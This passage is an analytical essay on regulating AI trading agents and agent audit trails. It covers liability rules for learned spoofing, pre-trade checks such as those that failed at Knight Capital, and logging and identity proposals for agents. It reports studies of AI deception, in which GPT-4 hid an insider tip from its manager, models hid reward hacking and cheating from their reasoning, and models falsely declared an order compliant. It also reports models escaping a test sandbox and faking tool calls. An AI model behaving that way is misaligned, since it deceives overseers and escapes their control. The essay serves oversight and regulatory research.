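A calculation shows how the main alternatives would change a firm's incentives. Suppose a learning program has a 20% chance of learning to spoof, which would cost other traders $1 million. Testing the program costs $50,000 and reduces the chance to 5%. This lowers the expected loss by $150,000, so testing is worthwhile for the market as a whole.

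The table assumes that regulators catch every spoof and make a liable firm pay for the full loss. For the supervision rule, it assumes a one-in-four chance that inspectors discover missing tests and impose a $400,000 fine.

| Rule | Firm's expected cost without testing | Firm's expected cost with testing |
|---|---|---|
| Intent required | $0 | $50,000 |
| Negligence in testing | $200,000 | $50,000 |
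| Failure to supervise | $100,000 | $50,000 |
| Strict liability | $200,000 | $100,000 |

Under the intent rule, the firm saves money by not testing, but under the other three rules testing is cheaper. Strict liability also makes the firm pay for spoofs that its tests miss, an expected $50,000. If the program would earn only $80,000, the firm would expect to lose money by running it under strict liability. Under a negligence rule, the firm would run it and make $30,000 after testing, while other traders would bear the expected $50,000 loss.

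These results depend on how often regulators catch spoofing. If they caught only one spoof in five and fined the firm no more than the loss, skipping the tests would again be cheaper under both negligence and strict liability. Regulators could respond with larger fines. The supervision rule has an advantage because an inspector can discover that a firm ran no tests even if nobody has noticed a spoof.

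Azzutti proposes combining a definition of manipulation centred on harm with a "multi-layered" system of criminal and administrative liability. Regulators could then fine firms for harmful effects, while courts reserve prison for people who meant to cause them. The main objection, as with Europe's Article 12, is that a trader placing an order cannot fully predict how other people's software will react.

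Measuring the harm is also difficult. One of the trading firms that testified against Coscia had lost $480 in 400 milliseconds, another had lost $10,000 in an hour, and a third had probably lost "low hundreds of thousands of dollars". The court could not trace all the losses through thousands of anonymous trades, so it accepted his $1.4 million gain as a substitute. For a learned spoof, the gain could badly understate the harm. In Byrd's simulation, the learner received less than 1% of what the fast traders lost.

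**Negligence in testing.** A negligence standard would punish a firm that failed to take reasonable care, and European rules already require algorithmic traders to test their systems. Yadav objects that even careful firms can produce algorithms that cause serious errors, leaving the victims without a remedy. A court would also have to decide what reasonable care means for a program that keeps learning. The AFM warns that further training can weaken safeguards that worked before, so earlier test results may be a poor guide to the program's later behaviour.

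**Failure to supervise.** Regulators already fine firms for gaps in surveillance. They fined JPMorgan without having to show that any of the unmonitored orders were manipulative. For trading programs that learn, the AFM wants minimum standards for recording model versions, retraining, changes to the program's objective and human interventions. These records would help to show whether a firm knew about a problem and what it did about it. But a firm can keep excellent records and still run a program that spoofs. The fine would also depend on the quality of the firm's supervision, not on how much other traders lost.

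Under strict liability, the firm operating the program would be liable even if it had taken every reasonable precaution. American law already comes close to this for a related offence, "violating" bids and offers. Kluchenek (2013) notes in *Deterring Disruption* that the ban appears to create strict liability, and that the CFTC reads it the same way. But that offence is easy to identify, because a regulator only has to compare the price a trader paid with the best price available.

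Spoofing has no such simple definition without intent. Strict liability for every cancelled order would cover almost everyone in the market, so lawmakers would have to define the offence by its effects or by a pattern of orders. That definition might discourage honest market makers whose cancellations happen to match it.

Besides holding firms fully accountable for their systems, the AFM suggests that every agent able to place orders should have a "sponsor-of-record", a person or company that answers for it. An agent created by another agent would inherit that agent's regulatory status. This would stop a firm from blaming its software or a subsidiary agent that nobody admits to owning.

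The AFM presented its findings as a basis for debate, so the sponsor requirement is only a suggestion. Even with such a requirement, a regulator that identified the sponsor at once could still be unable to prove an offence under the American spoofing ban.

### Can a model's reasoning serve as a chat message?

Unlike Byrd's learner, a language-model agent often writes out its reasoning before it acts. If it wrote that it was placing large bids to make others expect a price rise, and then cancelled the bids, an investigator would have text that closely resembles a confession.

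Prosecutors in Smith's case used chats in a similar way. The traders had told colleagues which orders they wanted to fill, and the trading data showed that they placed large orders on the other side and quickly cancelled them. The chats were persuasive because they matched the data and because the traders wrote them at the time, to colleagues they had little reason to mislead.

Traders' statements meant for investigators were less reliable. Before a compliance review, Nowak told a colleague, "Remember, every order we placed, we intended to trade." Christopher Jordan, a third JPMorgan trader, who was convicted separately, swore in 2010 that he had never placed an order he did not intend to execute, but in 2018 he told an FBI agent that he had.

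Language models can also give different accounts to different readers. In the 2023 insider-trading experiment described earlier, Scheurer and colleagues at Apollo Research gave GPT-4 a private space for reasoning. GPT-4 acknowledged the insider tip there, but gave other reasons for the trade in its report to its manager. The report alone would have misled an investigator about why GPT-4 made the trade.

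Private reasoning can also leave out what influenced a model. Chen, Benton and colleagues at Anthropic tested this in *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2025). They asked models multiple-choice questions with and without a hint at an answer. If a model switched to the hinted answer, the hint had probably influenced it, so they checked whether its reasoning mentioned the hint. On average, Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned it 25% of the time and DeepSeek R1 39%.

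In another experiment, researchers trained models in settings where a scoring flaw rewarded wrong answers. The models learned to exploit the flaw in more than 99% of cases, but in most of the settings they mentioned it in their reasoning less than 2% of the time. Similarly, if a firm trained a language model by rewarding it for trading profits, the model could learn to place false bids while mentioning only ordinary market making in its reasoning.

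These models are old, so the exact percentages may not apply to current ones. But newer models can also write misleading accounts of their actions, as DeepSeek V4 Pro did in ReguSim when it declared a rule-breaking order compliant.

Reading a model's reasoning is still useful. Baker, Huizinga and colleagues at OpenAI found in 2025 that a monitor caught far more cheating on programming tasks when it could read the model's reasoning as well as its actions. But when they penalised the model for reasoning about cheating, it learned to cheat without mentioning this in its reasoning. A trading firm that trains its agent to avoid suspicious reasoning could therefore lose its best evidence of manipulation without stopping the manipulation.

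The AFM advises against treating a language model's output as compliance evidence unless people can trace it to source data and review it. The advice mainly concerns models that write reports about trading, but the same caution makes sense for a model's account of its own trades.

An incriminating passage deserves more weight than an innocent one. If an agent describes a plan to mislead other traders and the order record matches it step by step, the match is unlikely to be a coincidence. A passage that gives providing liquidity as the only goal may leave out the agent's real strategy.

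Even an accurate confession from the program would reveal the program's plan, not necessarily its operator's. The prompt is better evidence of the operator's intent. A prompt that tells an agent to place decoy orders is equivalent to Coscia's request to Park, and a prosecutor could use it in much the same way. A prompt to maximise profit is no more incriminating than the same goal given to a learning trader.

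Investigators can also use Chen and colleagues' method to test an agent's explanation. Suppose an agent sells 1,000 shares, cancels its large bids and writes that it cancelled them because of bad news. The investigators rerun the decision 100 times with the news and 100 times without it. The agent cancels 95 times with the news and 94 times without it, so the news evidently made little difference. They then restore the news but remove the sale, and the agent cancels only 12 times. This is good evidence that the sale triggered the cancellations, despite the agent's explanation.

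As with a learning trader, this requires the exact version of the model and the inputs it received. The AFM warns that outside suppliers may not give trading firms enough access to logs, data and version histories to reconstruct a decision. If a firm rents its model, the supplier could replace it before the investigation begins.

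## Checks that stop an order before it reaches the market

Pre-trade checks let a broker reject an order before anyone has lost money and without proving the sender's intent. But regulators designed them mainly to prevent accidents and excessive risk, and the checks cannot distinguish a deceptive order from a genuine one of the same size and price.

The SEC adopted the American version, the market access rule, six months after the flash crash of May 2010. It cited the effect of erroneous orders as one of its main reasons, according to Bloomberg Law's *Clearly Erroneous Trades, Circuit Breakers, and Related Developments*. The rule, in the Code of Federal Regulations' *17 CFR § 240.15c3–5* (2011), covers brokers that trade on an exchange themselves or let customers trade through their connection. The EU's rules for algorithmic trading firms, in the European Commission's *Commission Delegated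 Regulation (EU) 2017/589* (2017), are more detailed. Both generally require the broker to control the checks itself, so a customer's program cannot raise its own limits.

### How Knight Capital lost $460 million

In 2012 the broker Knight Capital handled about a tenth of trading in listed American shares. The SEC's *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013) describes what happened when Knight updated its order router, the software that split customers' orders into smaller ones and sent them to exchanges.

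A technician failed to copy the new code to one of eight servers. That server still contained a function that Knight had stopped using in 2003, and the new code reused the signal that had switched that function on. The old function was supposed to stop sending small orders once it had filled the customer's order. But in 2005 Knight had moved the code that counted filled shares and had not retested the function.

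On the morning of 1 August, 212 small customer orders reached the faulty server. In 45 minutes the router turned them into more than 4 million trades for 397 million shares. Knight was left with $3.5 billion of shares it did not want and had sold $3.15 billion of shares it did not own. It lost more than $460 million.

Before the market opened, an internal system sent staff 97 emails that mentioned the error, but Knight had not designed them as alerts and nobody acted on them. The unwanted shares piled up in an account with a $2 million limit, but Knight had not connected that limit to an automatic block. Knight's positions grew by an average of about $2.5 million a second, so a block could have stopped the orders almost immediately. Senior staff saw the positions growing on a monitoring screen, but it did not display the limits and fell behind when trading was heavy. The technology team then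 removed the new code from the seven servers that were working correctly, and those servers began sending unwanted orders too.

The average trade was for only about 100 shares. Checking each order separately would have revealed little wrong, because the danger was in the total.

### From testing to the trading halt

EU firms must test a trading algorithm before they use it and after any substantial update, in an environment separate from their live systems. The tests must ensure that the algorithm doesn't behave in unintended ways or contribute to disorderly trading. Someone chosen by senior management must approve its release, and the firm must limit how many instruments, orders and exchanges it starts with. Once a year, the firm must also check that its systems can handle twice the highest volumes of messages and trades from the previous six months. The American rule requires brokers to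 review their controls at least once a year and the chief executive to certify them, but it doesn't prescribe tests for algorithms.

ESMA's non-binding *Supervisory Briefing on Algorithmic Trading in the EU* (2026) lists retraining among the changes after which firms should consider testing again. It also warns that many small recalibrations can add up to a large, untested change. A firm that follows this advice could have to run tests every day if its program retrains every night.

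**Limits on price, size and position.** A price collar blocks orders priced outside a set range. Other limits cap an order's value and the number of shares in it. American brokers must also reject apparent duplicates and any order that would take a customer, or the broker itself, over a credit or capital threshold.

ESMA expects firms to apply size limits to the whole order as well as to the pieces it is split into, because a mistaken order can be enormous even if every piece is small. FINRA's *Market Access Rule* describes firms that relied on several separate controls without combining their results, and so missed, for example, a customer sending excessive messages across different connections and exchanges.

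ESMA also distinguishes hard blocks, which a trader cannot override, from soft blocks, which warn the trader that an order is close to a limit. It recommends that overriding a soft block take some effort, such as entering the order again. This gives a person a chance to notice a typing mistake, but it would do little to restrain a program that automatically confirms every warning.

A gate can use **self-match prevention** to reject an order that would trade with another order from the same account. Neither the American rule nor the EU's list of pre-trade controls specifically requires this check. The check works only if the gate can link both orders to the same owner, so it would not stop two colluding traders from passing shares back and forth.

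EU firms must use message throttles, which cap the number of orders, changes and cancellations they send. They must also limit how often a strategy can repeat itself. A strategy that reaches the limit stays off until a designated employee restarts it. Exchanges also limit how many orders each member can send per second, under rules reproduced in the FCA's *Article 18 Prevention of disorderly trading conditions*.

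An EU firm must have a kill switch that can immediately cancel any or all of its unfilled orders. To cancel selectively, the firm has to know which algorithm, trader or client was responsible for each order. Cancelling orders does not undo trades. If Knight had stopped its router after ten minutes, it would still have had about $1.5 billion of unwanted positions, assuming they built up at a steady pace. A program can also keep sending new orders after the firm cancels the old ones, so the firm must also be able to shut down the program.

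The last layer of checks is the trading halt, which the exchange imposes. American exchanges pause trading in a share when its price moves too far too quickly, and EU exchanges must also have ways to manage volatility. A halt applies to everyone, including traders who did nothing wrong.

### What these checks cannot judge

The table compares how the checks would treat Knight's orders and the small spoof described earlier, in which account A bid for 6,000 shares, sold 1,000 to account B and cancelled its bids.

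| Check | Knight's runaway orders | Account A's spoof |
|---|---|---|
| Price collar | Stops only those far from the market price | Passes: the bids are within two cents of the best bid |
| Maximum order size | Passes: trades averaged about 100 shares | Passes unless the limit is below 3,000 shares |
| Automatic position limit | Stops them within seconds | Passes if A can afford $60,000 of shares |
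| Self-match check | Unlikely to help | Passes: A sells to B |
| Message limit | Probably stops them | Passes: A sends only five messages |
| Kill switch | Stops them once somebody uses it | Too slow: the spoof takes 2.3 seconds |
| Trading halt | Stops them only in shares that moved sharply | Passes: the price rises one cent |

A's bids look exactly like those of an investor who wants 6,000 shares until A cancels them, and a gate that refused cancellations would also leave honest traders stuck with stale orders. The European Commission therefore requires a separate surveillance system for manipulation, which generally must produce its alerts by the start of the next trading day. Real-time alerts about disorderly trading must arrive within five seconds. At Knight's average pace, even a five-second delay would have added about $12 million of positions.

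A gate could stop A with a tighter size limit. Nandi and colleagues tested a cap on an account's total waiting orders on each side of the book, set at twice the normal depth at the best price. If normal depth were 1,200 shares, as in the earlier example, the cap would be 2,400 and the gate would reject A's first bid. It would also reject the same bid from an investor who really wanted to buy 3,000 shares.

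In their simulator, this cap barely affected two programs carrying out large orders for investors, but it reduced a patient market maker's volume by 31%. The market maker's profit did not clearly fall. Halving the cap almost entirely shut out the two largest market makers. A throttle on accounts that had cancelled more than 90% of their recent orders also reduced one honest market maker's volume by 9%. Traders in real markets cancel nearly all their limit orders, so a 90% threshold could affect many of them.

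### Two Claude models behind a gate

The same study tested gates on the two Claude models described earlier, Haiku and Sonnet, whose only conduct alerts in 1,680 simulated sessions were for self-matches. These alerts disappeared because the gates rejected any order that would have traded with the agent's own waiting orders.

The stricter gate, which included the cap on total orders, also reduced Sonnet's two-sided trading by about 15%. This measure counts whichever is smaller in a session, the amount bought or the amount sold. The gate rejected 89 of Sonnet's orders:

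- 63 would have given it waiting orders at more than two prices on the same side.
- 16 would have been self-matches.
- 9 would have exceeded the cap on total orders.

Most of the rejections were unrelated to the behaviour that had raised the alerts. A firm that wanted only to prevent self-matches could probably have used the self-match check alone and rejected far fewer orders.

Nandi and colleagues also tried adding one sentence about proper conduct to the agents' instructions. Without a gate, this reminder cut Sonnet's self-matching from 10 of 30 market-making sessions to 2, and did not measurably reduce its trading. Haiku rarely self-matched even without the reminder and traded about a fifth less with it, so an instruction that improves one model's conduct can make another unnecessarily cautious.

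### When zero alerts are guaranteed

A firm might report that its agent has traded for a year without an alert. Nandi and colleagues show that the gate can guarantee this result before the agent places any orders.

Suppose the gate limits an account's waiting orders on one side to m times normal depth, and the detector raises an alert only if a suspicious group of orders reaches k times normal depth. Let D be the highest normal depth at the time the trader entered any order in the group. Then, if m is smaller than k:

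quantity waiting ≤ m × D < k × D

The gate checks the total when it accepts the last order in the group. After that, the orders can shrink as they trade or as the trader cancels them, but they cannot grow, so the group can never reach the detector's threshold. In the study, the gate's limit was twice the normal depth (m = 2) and the detector's threshold was three times the normal depth (k = 3). With a normal depth of 1,200 shares, the gate would stop the account at 2,400 shares, and the detector would not flag it below 3,600.

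A scripted trader followed the same script with and without the cap, repeatedly displaying and cancelling large orders. This detector raised an alert in all 40 sessions without the cap and in none with it. The cap had made the script's false orders smaller and less profitable, but the absence of alerts was not evidence that the trader was honest.

Sonnet had no alerts behind the gate, but the log of rejected orders contained 16 attempted self-matches, orders that would have traded with its own. Anyone studying how an agent behaves should therefore examine the orders the gate rejected as well as those it accepted.

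In the study's adversarial tests, adaptive traders avoided the hand-written detectors and still gained from misleading orders. A trained detector caught them, but it had learned from the same general kind of trading. It also flagged 15 of 100 sessions from an honest large market maker that often replaced its quotes. It flagged none of the 400 sessions from four other honest programs, so a firm using it would keep investigating the same innocent customer.

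### Trading agents without outside limits

People who build trading agents often start from published research designs. *Trading Agents or Market Crashers?* (Wang and Saxena, 2026) examined 15 designs based on language models. None of the papers described a way to halt trading without waiting for the model to respond. EU firms must be able to cancel orders immediately.

Seven of the designs came with code, and none of that code enforced a position limit or a stop-loss outside the model. A limit written only into a prompt works only if the model follows it, and ReguSim showed that a model can note a price limit and then break it. Four of the seven releases also lacked a component that their paper or documentation described, and in one of them the missing component was the risk-management agent.

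Market rules apply to brokers and trading firms, so these gaps do not mean the researchers broke any. None of the released code could send an order to an exchange. Anyone using it for real trading would have to add a connection, and a broker's checks would then apply to the orders. But a broker's credit limits mainly prevent customers from running up debts they cannot pay, and a customer whose agent panic-sells everything may stay well within those limits.

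Pre-trade checks matter more as ordinary investors start using agents. According to Wang and Saxena, the brokerage Robinhood had reported more than 150,000 accounts with agentic trading by September 2026.

Wang and Saxena also simulated a market in which hundreds of agents traded the same share, using decisions measured from three language models. A single false headline caused a crash in every run with 400 agents. The exchange's trading pause was not triggered in any of the 300 runs with a headline. Automatic halts that bypassed the language model prevented the crashes, and so did strict loss limits outside it. The result depends on the simulated market, but it suggests that exchange halts may be a poor substitute for controls on each agent.

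### Stopping many agents at once

The Bank of England is using simulations, including its work on Project Logos, to explore whether markets need broader controls. In *Agents of change*, Breeden (2026) raised the possibility of new circuit breakers or kill switches that could limit or stop trading across a whole market if faulty AI models caused a crash, but she did not propose a particular design. She also said that having a person oversee every action by an agent was unlikely to be realistic.

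The following month, the Bank of England asked in its *Financial Stability Report* (2026) whether regulators had enough information to notice harmful collective behaviour by AI systems, and the means to contain it. To use a kill switch on AI agents, regulators would have to know which orders came from agents and tell a faulty reaction from a justified response to bad news.

Switching off many agents at once could also make a crash worse. In Wang and Saxena's false-headline runs, the agents were all selling, so halting them removed the selling pressure on the price. But if the agents were market makers, halting them would remove bids while other investors were trying to sell.

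Suppose agents had placed the bids for 800 of the 1,200 shares in the first spoofing example. If a kill switch cancelled the agents' orders and left everyone else trading, bids for only 400 shares would remain. Someone who needed to sell 1,000 shares could sell 400 and would have to find buyers for the other 600 at lower prices. Halting the whole market would stop the sellers too, but investors who urgently needed cash would have to wait, and the book might still be thin when trading resumed.

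European rules account for a version of this problem at individual firms. A firm must be able to shut down an algorithm without creating disorderly trading, and ESMA recommends that kill switches come with gradual procedures. A market-wide switch could likewise begin by blocking agents' new sell orders while leaving their existing bids in place. But operators would be forced to buy as the price fell unless their agents could cancel those bids, and if cancelling were allowed, many agents might do so at once and the buyers would disappear anyway.

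## Recording and identifying AI agents outside markets

Exchanges keep a record of every order a trading agent sends, but agents that browse the web, write messages, call software tools and make payments leave traces in many separate places. The company that supplies the model has some of the records, an email service, shop or bank has others, and usually nobody is responsible for combining them.

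### What an agent's audit trail would contain

Suppose a company tells its purchasing agent to buy 500 office chairs as cheaply as possible. A supplier charges $100 a chair, or $90 on orders of at least 2,000. The agent reserves 2,000 chairs at $90, then cancels 1,500 under the supplier's free-cancellation terms. The supplier's software still charges $90 for each of the remaining 500, so the company saves $5,000 through a trick much like spoofing.

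| Field | In the example | Who can see it |
|---|---|---|
| Agent and model version | The purchasing software and the exact model behind it | Operator, model provider |
| Operator | The company buying the chairs | Model provider, supplier, payment company |
| Instruction | Buy 500 chairs as cheaply as possible | Operator, model provider |
| Action | Reserves 2,000 chairs | Operator, model provider, supplier |
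| Counterparty | The supplier | Operator, model provider, payment company |
| Time | Reserves at 10:00, cancels at 10:20 | Each of them, by its own clock |
| Withdrawal or reversal | Cancels 1,500 chairs | Operator, model provider, supplier |
| Result | 500 chairs for $45,000 | Operator, supplier, payment company |

The supplier can see that a large order shrank, which happens for many honest reasons. It cannot see the instruction, which shows that the company never wanted 2,000 chairs.

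Companies that can see what agents do may not record it. *The 2025 AI Agent Index* (2026) examined 30 prominent agents, mainly through public documentation. Ten gave users detailed traces of the agent's actions and reasoning, and six gave only summaries of the reasoning. Twelve either offered no usage monitoring or only notified users when they reached a limit. The companies may keep fuller logs internally, and some products have probably changed since.

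Proposed log formats cover most of the fields. *Agentic process evidence* (Kainan and Hershman, 2026) describes a format for agents that write software. Kainan and Hershman work for JFrog, which sells tools for storing and distributing software. Their format records prompts, tool calls, replies and times. It has separate fields for the model the agent requested and the dated release that produced the reply, but both are optional. Missing version information can cause trouble even in a laboratory. In the MOON experiment, the settings file did not record which version of the code had run or whether the gate was on, so Li and colleagues had to rely on a separate list.

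Kainan and Hershman require the name of an accountable owner. Elsewhere, many agents log in through their user's account or with a shared key, so a website may not be able to tell the agent from the user.

An investigator interpreting an instruction also needs to know what the agent was allowed to do. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (2026) therefore recommends logging the agent's permissions at each step, including any that another agent passed on to it. The company in the example may have approved the purchase without approving the oversized reservation.

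The counterparty is easiest to record when it is another agent. A sample log entry in *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) has fields for the verified identities of both agents. But 21 of the 30 agents in the Index had no documented practice of disclosing that they were AI, so a person dealing with one may not know to record it as an agent.

Neither format has a dedicated field for withdrawals. The reservation and the cancellation would appear as two tool calls, and an investigator would have to notice that the second undid most of the first. The result field would not help, because it records whether a task was completed, failed or, in the *Guide*'s version, rejected, and the chair purchase would count as completed.

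### Can anyone trust the agent's own log?

Kainan and Hershman want to attach a digital signature to each record so that any later change is detectable. They acknowledge that a signature does not prove the record is complete or true, and that somebody could still delete the whole record. They describe a design but report no results from using it.

The agent may also produce false entries. In July 2026, OpenAI models that were supposed to be isolated during a cybersecurity test reached the internet and compromised systems at Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. According to Kainan and Hershman, an independent review found that about 1,200 agents had exchanged messages they were not supposed to share, and that roughly 7% of the transcripts it evaluated contained faked tool calls.

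An investigator therefore needs to check the agent's log against the other party's records, as a bank can check its order data against the exchange's. In the chair example, the supplier's list of reservations would show whether any were missing from the agent's log.

### A count of 177,000 tools

Without access to private logs, a government can still examine the tools that developers publish for agents. *How are AI agents used?* (Stein, 2026), a study from the University of Oxford and the UK AI Security Institute, a government research body, covers published tools that use the Model Context Protocol (MCP). MCP is the most common open standard for connecting agents to other software. Developers package one or more tools into a small program called an MCP server. One server might let an agent read a calendar, while another lets it send cryptocurrency.

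Stein searched the code-sharing site GitHub and a registry called Smithery, and found 73,338 possible servers. Removing duplicates, unpopular entries and anything that was not a working server with clearly described tools left 19,388 servers with 177,436 tools. Claude Sonnet 4.5, a language model, sorted the tools by whether they gather information, analyse it or act on something outside the agent. Human reviewers who labelled samples of the tools without seeing the model's answers agreed with it 81% of the time.

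Stein estimated use from monthly downloads, which were available for 3,854 of the servers.

| Measure | Early figure | February 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Share of use from tools that take action | 27% (November 2024) | 65% |
| The same share among registered companies' tools | 21% (November 2024) | 71% |
| Share of use from general-purpose tools | 41% (November 2024) | 50% |
| Servers with payment tools | 47 (January 2025) | 1,578 |
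| New servers with signs of AI help in writing them | 6% (January 2025) | 62% |

Most of this activity has little to do with money. Software and IT accounted for 67% of tools, and servers that mainly offered such tools received 90% of downloads. Business management, finance and customer service together accounted for 18% of tools and 5% of downloads.

When the tools were matched to occupations, jobs in which decisions have serious consequences generally had few action tools, but financial jobs of this kind had more than the overall pattern predicted. Some of the tools execute trades. Stein also found a trend towards direct payments in cryptocurrency, which are harder to reverse than ordinary payments.

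In 13 months, the number of payment servers rose about 34-fold and the total number of public tools rose about 36-fold. Payments therefore grew roughly in line with public tools overall, although the comparison is approximate because a server can contain many tools.

Counting the tools made for AI agents can give an early warning. A tool for using a Coinbase cryptocurrency wallet appeared on GitHub in January 2025, months before Coinbase announced its agent wallet on its website. Surveys of regulated firms had not yet picked up such wallets when Stein wrote. The monitoring is part of a collaboration between the Institute and the Bank of England.

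But this method shows only what agents could do, much as counting the trading terminals sold would not show which orders traders placed. A download does not show that anybody used the tool, and Stein had to assume that each download of a server meant one use of every tool on it. The count also leaves out private tools and many that run on remote servers.

Download figures are least informative about general-purpose tools. A tool that sends cryptocurrency has an obvious function, but an agent with a web browser could reserve chairs, post a rumour or open a brokerage account, and the figures would be the same. Stein expects the method to become less informative as such tools spread, and to stop working if agents build their own tools whenever they need them.

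### Identifiers and activity logs

*Visibility into AI Agents* (Chan, Ezell and colleagues, 2024) proposed a system for recording what agents do. Each agent would attach an identifier to important outputs, such as a purchase or a request to a website. The identifier could link to an "agent card" listing the underlying model, the agent's goals and permissions, its user and its developer. If several people reported a scam, a regulator could match the identifier on the payments to a card and ask the company running the agent to investigate it or shut it down.

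That company and the services the agent uses would each keep activity logs, with more detail for riskier work. Some logs might have to be kept after the agent stops running, because its effects can appear late and its user may start a new agent with the same memory. Chan and colleagues also suggest monitoring actions as they happen, which does not require storing a record of them.

Later work has made these ideas more specific. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) calls for identifiers that distinguish copies of the same agent, so that investigators can tell which of ten identical purchasing agents reserved the chairs. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) proposes that developers build the logging system, that the organisations using agents configure and protect it, and that whoever coordinates several agents keep their records consistent.

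Official standards are at an earlier stage. In February 2026 the cybersecurity centre of NIST, the American standards agency, was still asking what information an agent's identity should include and whether the identity should be permanent or last for a single task (NCCoE's *Accelerating the Adoption of Software and AI Agent Identity and Authorization* (2026)). A temporary identity would protect privacy but make it harder to notice that one agent cancels most of its large reservations month after month. By late October NIST staff had progressed to general design principles, which Booth (2026) presented in a blog post, *Design Tenets for Agent Identity Management Systems*. Doug Cossa, a senior American intelligence official, said in August that the government had no unified system for identifying agents across its agencies, according to PYMNTS's *US Intelligence Chief Calls for Digital IDs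 for AI Agents* (2026).

Private organisations are also building ways to verify agents or obtain a person's approval. *Agents are going rogue, and it's up to the identity sector* (McConvey, 2026) mentions two of them: GLEIF, which oversees the codes that identify companies in financial transactions, and FIDO, an alliance that develops login standards.

Few agents in the Index could prove their identity. Of the 30, seven published stable technical details that websites could use to recognise them, and six presented themselves as ordinary Chrome browsers. Only OpenAI's ChatGPT Agent signed its web requests cryptographically. The signature proves which product sent the request, but not which customer was using it.

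Companies already disagree about whether agents must identify themselves. Amazon threatened legal action against Perplexity because Perplexity's browser agent, Comet, did not identify itself. Perplexity has argued that its agents have the right to ignore websites' instructions to automated visitors because an AI assistant works just like a human one. Shops don't usually ask whether a customer's assistant is placing the order, but an AI assistant, unlike a human one, can visit thousands of shops at once.

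Kainan and Hershman found that existing legal rules require logs in some cases but do not specify a format, and that none requires a link between an agent's session and its outcome. According to *Engineering Trustworthy Agentic AI for Critical Systems* (2026), vehicle software must already be traceable from end to end, but agents in power systems, robotics and communication networks face no equivalent requirement. The paper predicts that such a requirement will probably come only after an incident, much as the flash crash led to the Consolidated Audit Trail.

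### What could take the place of an exchange

An exchange receives all its orders in one standard format, and a regulator can withdraw a trader's licence or access. Agents outside markets have no such single venue, and an agent that loses its account with one model provider may switch to another.

Coding agents come closest to having a single venue, because their changes usually have to enter a shared code repository before anyone uses them. Kainan and Hershman propose rejecting any change that arrives without a verifiable record. This would give operators a strong reason to keep logs in software, where agents are most active. A similar rule would be much harder to apply to emails or social media posts, which have no common point of approval.

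For other activities, regulators would have to rely on companies that each see part of what agents do.

| Company | What it could see | What it would miss |
|---|---|---|
| Model provider | Instructions, reasoning and tool calls that pass through its models | Agents on other models, and many later effects |
| Payment network | Payer, recipient, amount, time and refunds | Messages, and anything that costs nothing |
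| Tool or service platform | Every action on its own service | The instruction, and activity elsewhere |
| Cloud-computing provider | Unusually large deployments | Small deployments, and often what the agents are doing |

In the chair example, the payment network would see an ordinary $45,000 purchase, and the supplier would see the cancellation. The model provider could see almost the whole sequence, including the instruction to buy 500 chairs.

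Model providers are therefore the most informative place to look, and almost all the agents in the Index relied on models from OpenAI, Anthropic or Google. But some providers promise business customers not to keep logs, or to delete them quickly. Responsibility can also be split among several companies. HubSpot, for instance, sells a platform on which businesses build their own agents using a model supplied by another company. HubSpot cannot foresee every use, and its customers cannot inspect the model.

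Payments are easier to control than conversations. Agent wallets from companies such as Coinbase keep payment credentials away from the model and can check spending limits before releasing money. The gate in the MOON experiment worked similarly, but the agents' messages never passed through it. A wallet can therefore block a suspicious payment but not the messages that persuade others to pay. Li and colleagues point out that a payment through x402, a system that lets software pay over the web, must be securely tied to the request it is for. Without that link, an investigator would know that money had moved but not what it had bought.

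*The Agentic Regulator* (Kurshan, Balch and Byrd, 2025) proposes that financial regulators run their own software agents to collect anonymised data from many firms and look for patterns that no single firm could see. Financial firms already answer to those regulators, but outside finance, someone would first need the legal authority to demand the data from model providers, shops and payment companies.

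### Privacy, cost and power

A detailed log of a personal agent's activity could reveal much of its user's private life. An agent that manages someone's email, shopping and medical appointments will handle information the person would never give a broker. Chan and colleagues warn that governments or companies could find agents easier to watch than people, because much of the agents' activity passes through a few providers.

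One proposal would give most officials only summary statistics, and require a good reason and independent approval before anyone sees identifiable records. There is a precedent in financial markets, where the CFTC collects personal details only from futures traders above a certain size. By analogy, an agent that moves $1 million a day would face stricter recording than one that orders groceries.

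Cryptography can help with identification. *A Novel Zero-Trust Identity Framework for Agentic AI* (2025) explores zero-knowledge proofs, which let someone prove a fact without revealing the underlying information. An agent could prove that it was authorised to spend $50,000 without naming its operator. This would reassure a supplier, but it wouldn't help an investigator who needs to read the agent's messages. Removing names protects privacy less in messages than in market orders, because an email about a person's illness or divorce may identify them anyway.

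Storage costs are probably manageable. Suppose a million agents each produce 1,000 events a day, or one billion in total. At the Consolidated Audit Trail's cost of about $0.74 per million events, recording them would cost $740 a day. An event might contain a whole email or web page, so suppose it costs a thousand times as much to record as a stock-market event. The total would be about $270 million a year, or $270 per agent. That would be reasonable for a business agent handling large contracts, but excessive for one that books restaurant tables. The estimate leaves out the cost of connecting and interpreting the records. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* identifies the links between events as the most expensive part to record and search.

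Mandatory identifiers could also strengthen the largest AI companies. If banks and shops accepted only agents from a few approved providers, users would have to choose one of them, even if it logged too much or worked poorly in their language. Chan and colleagues suggest free, open-source identifiers certified by a non-profit body modelled on Let's Encrypt, which issues free security certificates to websites. This would keep the market open, but a certificate available to anyone would show only that an agent had a consistent name. A regulator would still need to find a person or company responsible for it.

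Operators can avoid model providers by downloading an open-weight model, whose trained parameters are publicly available, and running it on their own computers, so that no provider sees the agent's instructions or reasoning. Chan and colleagues reply that such agents still need outside services, which could refuse requests that lack an identifier. Large operations might also rent computing power, and the cloud company could ask for proof that they keep logs.

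These measures would work best where a service already checks its customers, as banks do, and poorly on an open website, where an agent can use a browser and pass as a person. Stricter identity checks could keep out some disguised agents, but people would have to identify themselves too. Chan and colleagues suggest looking for ways to prove that a visitor is human without revealing who they are. A person could still pass such a check and then hand the account to an agent.

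## Detecting manipulation when an agent can do almost anything

An investigator with a complete log of an agent's actions could still fail to recognise manipulation in it. Market detectors have four advantages: traders can take only a few types of action, a public price shows the effect, many comparable traders show what is normal, and regulators have a list of known schemes. Investigators may have none of these advantages when an agent writes emails, browses the web and makes deals.

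### What market detectors rely on

Byrd's spoofing detector had to distinguish only four kinds of event: buy orders, sell orders and the cancellation of each. A general agent can do far more. Stein explains that an agent's tools determine its action space. The agent's log may not show what it did. For example, if one of its tools controls a mouse, the log may record only clicks.

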